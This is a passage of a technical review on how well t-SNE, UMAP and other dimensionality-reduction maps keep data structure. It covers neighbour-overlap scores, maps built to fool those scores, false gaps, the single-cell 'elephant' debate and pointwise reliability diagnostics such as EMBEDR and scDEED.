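Suppose a map has two clusters of 1,000 dots, each 1 unit across, with a gap of 10 units between them, and preserves every neighbour ranking within the clusters and every ratio between local radii. If one cluster is then enlarged to three times its width, every dot is still closer to all the others in its cluster than to any dot outside, and the distances within each cluster keep their order. Overlap, trustworthiness and continuity therefore remain perfect for k up to 999 (where they are defined), but the enlarged cluster is a ninth as dense as before.

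If the two clusters have the same mix of radii in the representation, and the base-10 logs of those radii have a standard deviation of 0.1, the density correlation drops from 1 to 0.39. The cluster could grow to almost seven times its width, making it nearly 49 times sparser, before any neighbour score changed.

Kazanskii's test with three artificial clusters comes close to this case. The clusters had about the same number of points but standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The t-SNE map had a trustworthiness of 0.997, but the correlation between the log concentrations was only 0.17.

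A map can even reverse the densities. PaCMAP, a neighbour-based method, had a density correlation of −0.53 on the stomach cells in *DMT-Dens*, so crowded regions tended to look sparse and vice versa.

A map can also have a high density correlation but a low neighbour overlap. *DMT-Dens* normally concentrates its training on the pairs of points that the map represents worst. In one experiment with six variants, the one that weighted all pairs equally had the highest density correlation and the lowest neighbour overlap on all three datasets. On MNIST, the density correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.90, while the overlap fell from 0.31 to 0.12.

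## Can a map keep neighbours and still mislead?

Cutting a circle of 1,000 evenly spaced points between two of them and laying it out as a straight line destroys the loop but preserves 99.7% of the points' ten-nearest-neighbour relations. On the circle, each point's ten nearest neighbours are the five on each side. The point at one end of the line loses the five that were across the cut, the next point loses four, and so on, for 15 losses at each end. The line therefore keeps 9,970 of the 10,000 relations. If the points were times of day and the cut was at midnight, the line would put the moments just before and just after midnight at opposite ends.

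The error barely affects the other scores. Trustworthiness is 0.99999, continuity is 0.997, and the distance to the tenth neighbour is right for 990 of the points. More data makes the error harder to detect, because at k = 10 the cut always breaks 30 neighbour relations. With 100,000 points, the overlap would be 99.997%. A larger k makes the error easier to detect. At k = 500 the overlap is about 87%, or 0.75 after correction for chance, which is low enough to reveal a problem in the broader layout but not to identify it.

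A tear separates neighbours only along its edges, and in a large dataset few points are near an edge. The tear in the six-point clock broke a sixth of its neighbour relations only because the clock had so few points.

### Maps trained to fool the scores

Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025), in *Necessary but not Sufficient*, produced misleading maps of real data automatically. Their method takes a dataset and an ordinary map of it, and then trains neural networks to make a false map that keeps a chosen score:

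1. Calculate the chosen score for each point of the ordinary map.
2. Train a network to predict this score from a point's vector and its position on the map. The real score changes in jumps as dots swap ranks, so it gives no gradient for training to follow, but the network's prediction does.
3. Train a second network to place each vector on the map. For the first 10 of 1,000 passes through the data it also learns to copy the ordinary map. After that, it can move the dots wherever the first network predicts a higher score.
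4. Alongside it, train a third network to recover each vector from its dot, which keeps the training stable.

They ran this on six datasets (three of small images and one each of smartphone motion recordings, news stories and emails), with up to 5,000 points from each. They made the ordinary maps with t-SNE, UMAP, multidimensional scaling and Isomap, an older method that measures distances along a neighbour graph. The targets were trustworthiness, continuity, the Jaccard index and *neighbourhood hit*, the share of a dot's nearest dots that have the same label. A fifth option targeted all four. Combining the datasets, methods and targets with four values of k from 1 to 51 gave 480 experiments.

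On the motion recordings, the false maps piled dots up in a corner and mixed the classes together. Yet trustworthiness fell by only 0.02 in the map made to target it, and continuity by only 0.01 in the map made to target that. Neighbourhood hit and the Jaccard index fell further when they were the targets, the Jaccard index by almost 0.2. In *What is a Good Projection*, Telea gives all four scores for one false map of these recordings. Trustworthiness fell from 0.99 to 0.98, continuity from 0.99 to 0.97, neighbourhood hit from 0.94 to 0.87 and the Jaccard index from 0.37 to 0.13.

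Those Jaccard values correspond to overlaps of roughly 0.54 and 0.23. The drop is obvious in comparison with the original map, but an overlap of 0.23 would not look suspicious on its own, since t-SNE maps of text embeddings often have about that much overlap.

The next table shows the results on MNIST when trustworthiness was the target. *Distance consistency* is the share of dots closer to their own class's centre than to any other class's centre.

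| Score | From Isomap | From UMAP | From t-SNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.76 → 0.91 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.95 → 0.94 |
| Continuity | 0.92 → 0.87 | 0.93 → 0.89 | 0.93 → 0.90 |
| True neighbours kept | 0.15 → 0.29 | 0.41 → 0.35 | 0.44 → 0.34 |
| Neighbourhood hit | 0.42 → 0.61 | 0.85 → 0.67 | 0.86 → 0.68 |
| Distance consistency | 0.49 → 0.27 | 0.85 → 0.53 | 0.80 → 0.52 |

Telea goes too far in calling the false maps completely meaningless. The one that started from Isomap keeps almost twice as many true neighbours as Isomap did, so its higher trustworthiness is justified. But this does not show that the large shapes on the map are real.

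Most readers would be suspicious of a pile of dots in a corner, so Machado and colleagues also made the false maps look more natural. They linked nearby points and ran five steps of a standard graph-drawing program. This spread the dots into rings, dumbbells and clouds of outliers that have no counterpart in the data, but the scores hardly changed, and some rose.

Distance consistency, neighbourhood hit, the share of true neighbours and the correlation between distances on the map and in the data were the clearest warning signs, but none of them worked every time. Scores based on all pairwise distances tended to fall when the networks targeted other scores. They may be less robust than this suggests, because the method never targeted them directly. It can only target scores that have a value for each point. The method also worked badly on the emails, which have only 57 coordinates, and in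 one case trustworthiness fell from 0.87 to 0.57.

Machado and colleagues conclude that a low score is a good reason to reject a map, but a high score doesn't show that the map is accurate. They think there is a slim chance that a bad map with a high score would arise in practice, for instance if t-SNE started from one and got stuck there. But ordinary maps can mislead in much the same way, even when nobody is trying to inflate the score.

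### Gaps that are not in the data

Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, scattered 3,000 points at random over a square with almost no thickness. PCA reproduced the square nearly perfectly in two dimensions. t-SNE at its default perplexity drew clumps separated by empty areas, even though the map's trustworthiness was 0.9999. *Tree-SNE* (2020) shows similar false clumps with 5,000 random points on a plane.

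A map can split a continuous region in two and still preserve most neighbour relations, because only points near the split lose neighbours. Suppose 10,000 points evenly fill a unit square, and a map cuts the square down the middle and pulls the halves apart. At k = 10, a point's neighbours lie within about 0.018, so only points within that distance of the split, 3.6% of the total, can lose any. These points lose about a fifth of their neighbours on average, which amounts to 0.8% of all neighbour relations. Once the gap is wide enough to separate those neighbours, widening it further does not change the neighbour overlap.

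UMAP is especially prone to wide gaps because it pulls groups of dots together too tightly. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP’s True Loss Function*, traced this to its shortcut for repulsion. In UMAP's published objective, the repulsion between points i and j has weight 1 − μ, where μ is the weight of the link between them. Most pairs have no link, so this is usually 1. But the program only pushes each dot away from a few random others, and they showed that the average weight this produces is

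(dᵢ + dⱼ) · m / 2n,

where dᵢ is the total weight of the links at point i, m is the number of random pushes for each attraction, and n is the number of points. The total dᵢ is usually close to log₂ k, whatever the size of the dataset, so repulsion gets weaker as n grows. On 86,024 worm cells with k = 30, the largest weight for any pair was 0.0043. With the usual five pushes, a typical weight would be about 0.0003.

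Damrich and Hamprecht ran UMAP on 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat ring with some width. They started the map from an exact copy of the data, so no change was needed, but UMAP still squeezed the ring almost to a line. When the ring was one of twenty identical rings in a larger dataset, all too far apart to share neighbours, its width disappeared completely. In the worm data, UMAP drew one cell type as nearly a line, although a PCA map showed that it varied in two directions.

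A thin streak on a UMAP map is therefore weak evidence that the data vary in only one direction, and a map of a subsample may look less sharply divided than a map of the full dataset. The weak repulsion also helps, because following UMAP's published objective exactly would produce useless maps. A layout in which all the dots fly apart would score better on that objective than the map UMAP actually draws.

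The gaps between clusters on a t-SNE map also depend on details of the program. t-SNE normally divides all the similarities on the map by their total. *ActUp* (2023) switched this step off and got much wider gaps, similar to those on a UMAP map.

### One map for strong and weak clusters

A t-SNE map can look exactly the same whether the clusters in the data are far apart or barely separated. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved this in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, using the fact that adding the same amount C to every squared distance leaves the link weights, and therefore the map, unchanged. The addition multiplies each term exp(−d²/2σ²) by exp(−C/2σ²). This factor is the same for all of a point's neighbours, so it cancels when t-SNE divides by the sum of the terms to get the weights.

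Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 10 apart. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance changes these distances to 100.005 and 100.499. Moving each point 70.7 units along its own new coordinate has this effect, so such a dataset can exist. Points in different clusters are now barely farther apart than points in the same cluster, but t-SNE draws the clusters as before.

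Bergam and colleagues measure separation with the *silhouette score*. For each point, this is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the rest of the point's own cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. In the example, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.005. They proved that for any clustered dataset, there is another with exactly the same possible t-SNE maps whose silhouette score is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's. They also built such a counterpart for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells.

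No neighbour score can detect the switch, because adding a constant to the distances doesn't change their order. The local radii change, because the constant makes them all nearly equal. Their rank correlation with the radii on the map would stay the same, but the slope or the range of the radii would reveal the switch.

This property is also useful because it lets t-SNE ignore independent noise in thousands of coordinates, which adds about the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose, the distances became more alike, but t-SNE still correctly showed two clusters. Whether t-SNE has exaggerated clusters or recovered them depends on whether the extra distance means anything, which the map can't show.

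UMAP behaves similarly. It subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour before calculating a weight, so adding a constant to all the ordinary distances leaves its weights unchanged. UMAP produced much the same clusters for the blood cells and their impostor, though in different positions. Reducing the number of dimensions with PCA before running t-SNE makes the invariance inexact, but datasets with very different separation still gave similar maps.

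When all the distances between points are nearly equal, small changes to them can greatly alter a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the distances by about 1% or less, and t-SNE produced completely different maps depending on the changes. They also proved that if t-SNE can settle on a map for one dataset, it can settle on the same map for another dataset of the same size whose distances are as close to equal as you like.

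t-SNE can also hide real clusters. In one test, it clearly separated 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, but adding a single point at the centre of the data destroyed the separation. The new point became a hub and took up much of the other points' link weight. With text embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles, adding 220 such points halved the silhouette score of the five topics on the map.

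Distant outliers had the opposite problem. Adding 1,100 of them left the news topics intact, because t-SNE drew them among the other articles. t-SNE places an outlier near some of its nearest neighbours, however far away they are. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones in with the rest, while PCA mostly kept them apart. A neighbour score does not penalise a map for drawing an outlier beside its nearest neighbours, but the outlier's local radius in the representation would reveal it.

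### Scoring a method on its own target

t-SNE and UMAP both start from a neighbour graph, and neighbour overlap then measures how much of nearly the same graph survives. *When Dimensionality Reduction Meets Graph (Drawing) Theory* (2024) compared the graphs inside the two programs with a plain graph of nearest neighbours. On a faithfulness score, UMAP's graph got 0.93 and t-SNE's 0.86. Damrich and Hamprecht go further and argue that UMAP effectively ignores its graded weights and tries to reproduce only the links.

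The circularity matters most when researchers use the score to choose a method or its settings. *NCP* (2026) presents a method for arranging circles by similarity, which needs a map as its starting layout. The paper tuned t-SNE and UMAP for neighbourhood preservation across eight datasets, then chose t-SNE partly because it scored higher on the same measure (0.392 to 0.351). That choice is sensible if the layout only needs to keep neighbours together, but the higher score does not show that t-SNE represents clusters or distances better. In *Metric Design != Metric Behavior*, Bae, Jeon and Seo (2025) warn that an evaluation made up mostly of neighbour scores will favour methods that optimise for neighbours.

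A neighbour score is still informative, as training error is for a machine-learning model. A program designed to preserve neighbours can do so badly, as the low overlaps on text embeddings show, and the score measures how badly. But a good score is little evidence that the map preserves anything the program wasn't designed to preserve.

van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, separate the two stages. They point out that the usual scores mostly test how well the layout follows the graph, and that nobody has settled whether k in the score should match the method's own number of neighbours. Their alternative tests the graph before any map exists, using labels such as the topic of each passage. Precision is the share of a point's link weight that goes to points with the same label. Recall measures how much of its labelled group a point is linked to. More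 neighbours tend to lower precision and raise recall.

If the graph hardly links the members of a group, no layout of it is likely to show them as a cluster. If the graph links them well but the map still scatters them, the problem is in the layout. The method needs labels, so it can't check a cluster that someone has just discovered on a map.

### Structure in noise

A neighbour score compares the map with the sample, including its chance features. If two vectors are close only because of measurement noise, placing them together still raises the map's score. McInnes and colleagues acknowledge that UMAP can find structure in noise, especially in small samples, and leave detecting such maps to future research.

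Lin and Fukuyama (2023), in *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise*, treat this as overfitting. In one experiment, they took 500 points on two interlocked circles in three dimensions, added seven empty dimensions and then added noise to all ten. They drew t-SNE maps at many perplexities and calculated trustworthiness against both the noisy data and the original circles. Trustworthiness against the noisy data was highest at a perplexity of 40, which is within the usual recommended range, but trustworthiness against the original circles was highest at 80. Of these two maps, only the one at 80 separated the circles, so using the ordinary score, which is calculated against the noisy data, would have meant picking the worse map.

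Real data have no noise-free version to compare a map with, so Lin and Fukuyama used the first few principal components to estimate the signal. For 864 human stem cells, the best perplexity was 40 when maps were scored against the full 500 dimensions and 120 when they were scored against five components. The map at 40 suggested that one cluster might be two, but a clustering of the original data did not support this. In all ten comparisons they summarise, both simulated and real, the best perplexity was larger when maps were scored against the signal than against the full data.

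How much larger the perplexity should be depends on how many components are counted as signal. With ten components instead of five, the best perplexity for the stem cells was only 60. The approach also assumes that noise mostly lies outside the leading components, but a small, real group of inputs may lie outside them too. Raising the perplexity works well as a test of robustness. A clump that disappears when the perplexity rises from 40 to 120 needs evidence from outside the map.

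### Scores that catch more

The simplest remedy is to report scores that measure different things. On the cut circle, the correlation between straight-line distances on the circle and distances on the line is only 0.63, which reveals an error that the neighbour scores at k = 10 almost entirely miss.

To find such combinations, Machado and colleagues grouped their 17 scores by how they varied together. Trustworthiness and continuity fell into separate groups, the Jaccard index and the share of true neighbours into a third, and most of the distance-based scores into a fourth. They recommend using one score from each group, plus four that didn't fit any group, including neighbourhood hit and distance consistency.

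Bae and colleagues did this on a larger scale, with 96 datasets and 300 maps of each, made with 40 methods. They found that several scores designed for clusters or global layout ranked maps much as the neighbour scores did, so a score's purpose is a poor guide to how it ranks maps. They recommend five scores: a measure of neighbour dissimilarity, trustworthiness and continuity combined, a version of trustworthiness that uses labels, stress (the mismatch between distances on the map and in the data), and a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

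Choosing one score from each group gave more consistent rankings of maps than choosing scores at random when there were at least five groups. The study has no independent measure of which maps were right, so the consistent rankings could still be wrong.

Other scores test clusters directly. Jeon, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Explaining the Inter-Cluster Reliability of Multidimensional Projections*, extend the idea of false and missing neighbours to groups. *Steadiness* penalises false groups, where the map combines separate clusters from the representation into one, and *cohesiveness* penalises missing groups, where the map splits up a single cluster from the representation.

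To calculate steadiness, the program picks a random dot, grows a cluster around it on the map, and then clusters the same points in the representation. If they fall into several pieces there, it penalises the map according to how much closer together it has drawn each pair of pieces, giving larger pieces more weight. It repeats this many times, for example 200 for 10,000 points, and subtracts the average penalty from 1. Cohesiveness works the other way round, starting from clusters in the representation and looking for pieces that the map has pulled apart. A cluster grown across the cut in the circle would fall into two pieces on the line, so cohesiveness should detect the cut if enough of the random starting points land near it.

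Jeon and colleagues report that their scores detected distortions that trustworthiness and continuity missed. The results depend on several choices, including the clustering program and the definition of distance. By default, the distance between two points is 1/(s + 0.1), where s measures how many near neighbours they share and ranges from 0 to 1. Two clusters with no shared neighbours are therefore 10 apart, however wide the gap between them. With these settings, the scores can detect a false split or merger but not an exaggerated gap.

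Ros and colleagues measure gaps with their *Warping Index*. They join neighbouring dots into triangles that cover the map, and compare the area of each triangle with that of the triangle formed by the same three vectors in the representation. They measure each area relative to the largest triangle in its space. The error for a triangle is the difference between the two areas divided by the larger one. The index is a weighted average of the sizes of these errors, and ranges from 0 for a perfect map to 1 at worst. Triangles that are large on the map get more weight, so large empty areas count most, which suits the way people look at a map.

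On the flat square, the index was 0.001 for PCA and 0.776 for t-SNE, although their trustworthiness differed by only 0.0001. The index separated the maps less clearly on 3,250 points in 700 dimensions, where a method that left artificial holes in its map scored 0.957 and an improved version without them scored 0.897. Triangles between high-dimensional vectors tend to have similar areas, and a flat map can't reproduce that, so even a good map of a model's activations may score close to 1. The colours of individual triangles may be more useful than the overall score for such a map, because they show which empty areas the map has stretched.

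## Can a map lose most neighbours and still be useful?

A map can lose most of each point's nearest neighbours and still show correctly which group the point belongs to. Single-cell biologists have argued for years over whether such maps are worth drawing. Their data have one vector per cell, with a coordinate for each gene's activity, and they routinely map these vectors with t-SNE or UMAP to look for cell types.

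### The case against the maps

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, measured how much such maps preserve, using datasets of 904 to 56,528 mouse cells. They represented each cell by the activity of about 2,000 highly variable genes, reduced these vectors with PCA (usually to 50 coordinates) and drew the maps with default settings. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the gene data with its 30 nearest neighbours on the map. The average Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) between the two sets was consistently above 0.7, which means an average neighbour overlap below 0.46.

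The principal components had already lost many of the original neighbours before the mapping. But the maps did not preserve the components' neighbours well either, with an average Jaccard distance above 0.8.

The map also distorted the broader layout. For each cell type, Chari and Pachter ranked the other types by their average distance, once in the gene data and once on the map. The correlation between the two rankings was at most 0.4. In one set of embryo cells, they found over 2.5 million small groups whose members were all about equally far apart. This distance was small in some groups and large in others, but the groups looked equally scattered on the UMAP map.

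Their best-known argument is a map in the shape of an elephant. They trained a neural network, Picasso, to place each cell in the plane and to reconstruct its gene activity from that position. According to the supplement by Chari and Pachter, training minimises

f · S + (1 − f) · R,

where R is the reconstruction error and S is the total distance between the dots and the points that make up the elephant. The program assigns each dot its own point in the shape, and a larger f forces the dots closer to these points.

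Chari and Pachter compared the elephant-shaped map with t-SNE and UMAP maps of three datasets, using one correlation for the distances between cell types and another for the spread within each type. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on the first and better on the second. They concluded that t-SNE and UMAP maps are similarly arbitrary. However, neither correlation depends on which cells are neighbours, so the comparison does not show whether the elephant keeps as many neighbours as a t-SNE or UMAP map.

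### The reply

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the comparison and got the same two correlations, then added four other scores. The t-SNE and UMAP maps kept more than 15% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours on all three datasets, while the elephant and PCA maps kept less than 5%. A cell's ten nearest dots also predicted its type correctly more than 90% of the time on the t-SNE and UMAP maps, but less than 62% of the time on the other two.

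Every map kept fewer than 40% of the neighbours. Most of the dots around a cell on the t-SNE and UMAP maps were therefore not its true nearest neighbours, but they were usually cells of the same type.

The other two scores measured whether cell types form separate groups on the map. t-SNE and UMAP led by more than 0.3 on the silhouette score and by more than 0.25 on a measure of how well clustering the dots recovers the cell types.

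The cell-type labels are a weakness in this evidence, because the original studies found the types by clustering. Chari and Pachter point out that common software gives the same neighbour graph to the clustering program and the mapping program, so the clusters and the map automatically agree to some extent. To address this, Lause and colleagues simulated a dataset with known types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated them. The neighbour-overlap result doesn't depend on labels.

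The silhouette score is less convincing. It was much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the gene data, which Lause and colleagues take as a sign that distances in the gene data are a poor guide to cell types. But t-SNE can draw barely separated clusters far apart, which would also raise the score. *On metrics for subpopulation detection in single-cell and spatial omics data* adds that the silhouette score is sensitive to the shapes of groups, which nonlinear maps often distort.

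The two papers also disagree about how well maps predict labels. Chari and Pachter used 50 neighbours and found that predictions were consistently worse from maps than from higher-dimensional versions of the data. Lause and colleagues used ten neighbours and found that t-SNE and UMAP predicted labels as well as the gene data or better. Both results could be right, because the papers used different datasets and different numbers of neighbours.

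In their reply, Lause and colleagues refute the claim that an elephant-shaped map is about as faithful as an ordinary one. They agree that distances on ordinary maps are distorted, and they don't address the rest of Chari and Pachter's paper.

### Whether neighbour overlap is the wrong measure

Herring and Lister (2025), in *The specious use of nearest neighbors for evaluating data structure retention*, go further and argue that nobody has shown that keeping nearest neighbours is a good measure of how well a map preserves structure. They propose a graph-based measure. By that measure, UMAP and t-SNE preserve the structure of single-cell data well and arbitrary shapes preserve it poorly. Their conference abstract gives no figures and doesn't define the measure, so it is weak evidence for replacing neighbour overlap.

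Lause and colleagues found that neighbour overlap also ranks the ordinary maps above the elephant-shaped map. Overlap may therefore be a reasonable check, as long as a low value isn't treated as proof of a poor map.

A map can lose most neighbours and still be useful because many neighbours are nearly interchangeable. Suppose 200 cells of one type differ mostly through measurement noise. If biologists could measure each cell again, its ten nearest neighbours would probably be quite different, but its type would be the same. A map that swaps these cells around loses overlap at k = 10 but little useful information. Consistent with this, Chari and Pachter's smallest dataset, 904 fairly uniform stem cells, lost relatively many neighbours, even though small datasets generally lost fewer.

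A simple calculation shows how much a low overlap can leave open. Suppose a dataset has 6,000 cells in ten equally large types, and two maps both have an overlap of about 0.15 at k = 10:

- On the first map, each cell's ten nearest dots are random choices from its 67 nearest neighbours in the data. The expected overlap is 10/67, or 0.15, but every dot comes from the closest 1% or so of the dataset. If those 67 neighbours are all of the cell's own type, so are all the dots around it.
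- On the second map, 15% of the nearest dots are true neighbours and the rest come from anywhere in the dataset. Only about 24% of the dots around a cell are of its own type.

The first map is a good guide to cell types and the second is a poor one, but telling them apart requires labels or a larger k. The ten shuffled clusters described earlier are a more extreme version of the first map.

Neither map would be much use for finding the cells most similar to a given one. This matters in Han's example of 100,000 tissue images from bowel cancer slides. A pathologist might look around a tumour image on a map for similar tissue, and overlap at k = 10 directly measures how well the map serves that purpose. On average, t-SNE kept 6.0 of a tumour image's ten nearest neighbours, UMAP 4.1 and PCA 0.4.

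The share of neighbours a map keeps is much less relevant to whether it separates two kinds of brain cell. Among 161,493 human interneurons, Han counted how often cells of one subclass appeared among the ten nearest neighbours of cells of another. The share was 1.6% in the reference vectors, 2.2% on a UMAP map and 9.0% on a PCA map, so UMAP kept the two subclasses almost as separate as they were in the reference vectors. Yet on the full collection of 1.38 million cell nuclei, even the best of Han's seven maps kept only about 12% of each nucleus's ten nearest neighbours.

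### Entity fidelity

If the right k depends on group size, no single k can suit a dataset whose groups differ greatly in size. Han's *entity fidelity* therefore sets k separately for each point. An entity is any labelled group, such as a cell type or all the passages about one company. For a point whose group has m members, k is m − 1, the number of other members. The point's score is its chance-corrected overlap at that k, and the map's entity fidelity is the average score over all points.

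For example, suppose a dataset of 1,001 points has one group of 11 and another of 301. The score uses k = 10 for the small group and k = 300 for the large one. If a point in each group has an overlap of 0.5, the corrected scores are 0.49 and 0.29. The second is lower because a random map would keep 30% of the neighbours at k = 300, compared with 1% at k = 10.

For a point i in a group of m points, the score measures whether the map keeps the m − 1 points closest to i, even if some belong to other groups. If two groups overlap heavily in the representation, a map could score well by preserving the overlap.

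Han tested whether the score predicts which groups a map loses. For a group of m points, the test compares the m points nearest the group's centre in the data with the m dots nearest its centre on the map. The *miss rate* is the share of the first set that is missing from the second. The table shows rank correlations with the miss rate. A strongly negative value means that groups with low scores tend to have high miss rates. The local score is the chance-corrected overlap at k = 10.

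| Groups | Entity fidelity | Local score |
|---|---|---|
| 33 subtypes of brain interneuron | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Blood-vessel lining cells from 29 tissues | −0.76 | −0.07 |

The advantage is greatest where group sizes vary. Across 24 types of brain cell, with 1,496 to 330,085 nuclei each, the correlation was still −0.90 after Han accounted for the local score, the global score and the overlap measured with the same k for every group. In a kidney dataset, it was −0.44. Where the groups are nearly equal in size, one well-chosen k gives the same information.

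Entity fidelity should predict the miss rate well almost by construction, because the miss rate also measures lost overlap at the size of the group, but from the group's centre instead of from its members. These correlations are good evidence that k = 10 is the wrong scale for judging large groups, but they don't show that entity fidelity predicts other kinds of loss, such as a group splitting into two islands.

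Han's most practical example uses compressed text embeddings rather than a two-dimensional map. The dataset has 8,356 passages from the annual reports of 106 companies, and each passage's embedding is compressed to a binary code. To retrieve a company's passages, the program used the codes to pick twice as many candidates as the company has passages, with a minimum of 100, then ranked them using the full embeddings. It missed 223 passages across 65 of the companies.

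PNC Financial Services, a bank, lost 17 of its 105 passages, even though its local score was 0.96. Checking only the ten nearest neighbours would have made the compression look almost harmless. The opposite happens on the single-cell maps, which lose individual neighbours but keep the types together. A score at k = 10 can therefore understate or overstate how well a large group stays together.

Entity fidelity, calculated from the codes before any retrieval, partly predicted the losses. Its rank correlation with the companies' miss rates was −0.74, compared with −0.44 for the local score. But PNC had only the 16th lowest entity fidelity of the 106 companies, so checking only the ten lowest would have missed it. PNC's local score of 0.96 was also measured after the ranking with full embeddings, so it is not directly comparable with an entity fidelity calculated from the codes alone.

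### Which claims survive a low score

With an overlap of 0.15 to 0.40 at k = 10, most of the 10 dots nearest to a point on the map are not among its 10 nearest neighbours in the original space, so the map can't support claims about which individual items are most alike. Claims about large groups may still be true, but they need group-level evidence.

Such claims can fail. Chari and Pachter examined cells from mouse embryos grown in the uterus and in culture, after a program had merged the two sets to remove technical differences. For each cell, they calculated the share of its 30 nearest neighbours that came from the same set. In one version of the data, the two sets were well mixed but appeared separate on the map, while the reverse happened in a version scaled differently. Two programs for merging pancreas cells also mixed them about equally well in the data, but on UMAP maps one seemed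 to have succeeded and the other to have failed. The reply by Lause and colleagues doesn't cover these cases. Anyone with the labels can calculate the same share directly from the original vectors.

A map can also separate labelled groups clearly and still give the wrong impression of them. Simply Statistics' *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* (2024) criticises a UMAP map of genetic data from All of Us, a large American health study. The map showed distinct clusters that seemed to match racial and ethnic groups. It would score well on a measure based on labels, but that wouldn't justify treating the gaps as real divisions between people.

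Researchers still disagree about whether maps are useful for exploring data. Chari and Pachter call them counter-productive, because researchers can adjust the settings until the picture fits their expectations. Lause and colleagues recommend maps for forming hypotheses, as long as researchers then test these in the original data. De Bodt and colleagues also defend maps, though Kobak belongs to both groups. They mention discoveries that began with a map, such as clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, and argue that clustering also involves subjective choices but attracts less criticism.

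Examples like these show that maps can lead to real discoveries, but they don't show how many false leads researchers follow. Neither Chari and Pachter nor Lause and colleagues count how often a pattern first seen on a map holds up in the original data. That count would be better evidence of how useful maps are for exploration than any neighbour score.

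## How can the unreliable parts of a map be found?

A map of 10,000 points can put 200 of them in the wrong place with little effect on its average score. Those 200 points may be the cluster that someone wants to write about, but they are only 2% of the data. If they go from keeping all their neighbours to keeping none, and the other points' scores stay the same, the mean overlap falls by 0.02. If they kept only 30% of their neighbours to begin with, as on a typical t-SNE map of text embeddings, it falls by 0.006.

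Colouring each dot by its own overlap works well on maps that keep most neighbours, but most large maps don't. UMAP's map of the Wikipedia paragraphs kept 8% of the ten nearest neighbours. If every neighbour had the same independent 8% chance of being kept, about 43% of the points would keep none, so a zero at one point is only weak evidence that the map is less reliable there. *Pointwise diagnostics* give each point a reliability score that should be easier to interpret, in some cases through comparison with a null dataset, whose structure has been removed.

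### EMBEDR

*EMBEDR* (Johnson, Kath and Mani, 2022) makes its null dataset by refilling each column of the data with random draws from that column. In the paper's single-cell data, each column is a gene, so every gene keeps its usual range of values but the relationships between genes disappear. EMBEDR then maps the real and the null data several times each, with the same method and settings.

For each point, the method calculates t-SNE-style link weights in the representation and the matching similarities on the map, then measures their mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The point's p-value is the share of null points, which come from structureless data, with a mismatch at least as small. A low p-value means the map preserves the point's neighbourhood better than most neighbourhoods in structureless data are preserved. Johnson and colleagues usually made 25 maps of each dataset,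 but found about three were enough to show the broad pattern.

Even in data with no structure, 5% of points, or 250 out of 5,000, have p-values below 0.05, and some of these could form a convincing patch.

The null also depends on the choice of coordinates, which matters more for AI models than for cells. Suppose the points lie evenly along the diagonal of a square, so that their two coordinates are always equal. Redrawing each coordinate separately scatters the points over the whole square. If we first rotate the axes so that one runs along the diagonal, the second coordinate is always 0, and redrawing gives another sample from the same line. Unlike genes, the coordinates of a model's activations often aren't natural units, so the test is worth trying with more than one set of axes.

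### scDEED

*Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (Xia, Lee and Li, 2024) uses a similar null but a much larger neighbourhood, by default the nearest half of the dataset. For each point, scDEED makes two lists of distances measured on the map. The first list is for the point's neighbours in the representation, ordered by how near they are there, and the second is for its neighbours on the map, nearest first. The point's reliability score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists.

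Suppose a point has the same four neighbours in both spaces, at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the map. If the map keeps their order, the lists are identical and the score is 1. If it swaps the nearest two, the first list becomes 2, 1, 3, 4 and the score is 0.8. If it swaps the nearest with the farthest, the score is −0.8.

scDEED then shuffles each gene's values among the cells, maps the shuffled data and calculates the same scores. It labels a real point *dubious* if its score is in or below the bottom 5% of the null scores, and *trustworthy* if it reaches the top 5%. Points in between get no label, so a point can do no better than chance without being dubious. A map of pure noise would have about 5% dubious points, and the share of trustworthy points is therefore at least as informative.

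The first test used 24,985 cells from Hydra, a tiny freshwater animal. On the published t-SNE map, with a perplexity of 40, scDEED labelled 4.77% of the cells dubious and 92.84% trustworthy. The map split one type of neuron into two distant clusters, one of which consisted of dubious cells. Xia and colleagues compared gene activity in the two clusters and found little difference. At a perplexity of 230, which minimised the number of dubious cells, the two clusters merged and 0.51% of all cells were dubious.

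scDEED can also detect false mergers. On a map of 62,167 immune cells used in cancer therapy, one cluster looked uniform but contained both dubious and trustworthy cells. The two sets had different gene activity, and 29% of the dubious cells came from an early stage of the experiment, compared with 48% of the trustworthy ones.

scDEED is a poor check on fine detail because it uses a large neighbourhood. The map of ten shuffled clusters keeps only 1% of the points' ten nearest neighbours, but scDEED would probably still classify most points as trustworthy because the distances between clusters would dominate the correlation.

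### LOO-map

t-SNE places all the dots together, so it has no rule for where a new vector would go. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, supply one, which they call LOO-map (for "leave one out"). It freezes every dot on a finished map and finds the position for one extra dot that minimises t-SNE's mismatch. If the extra vector moves smoothly through the representation, we would like its dot to move smoothly across the map, but sometimes it jumps.

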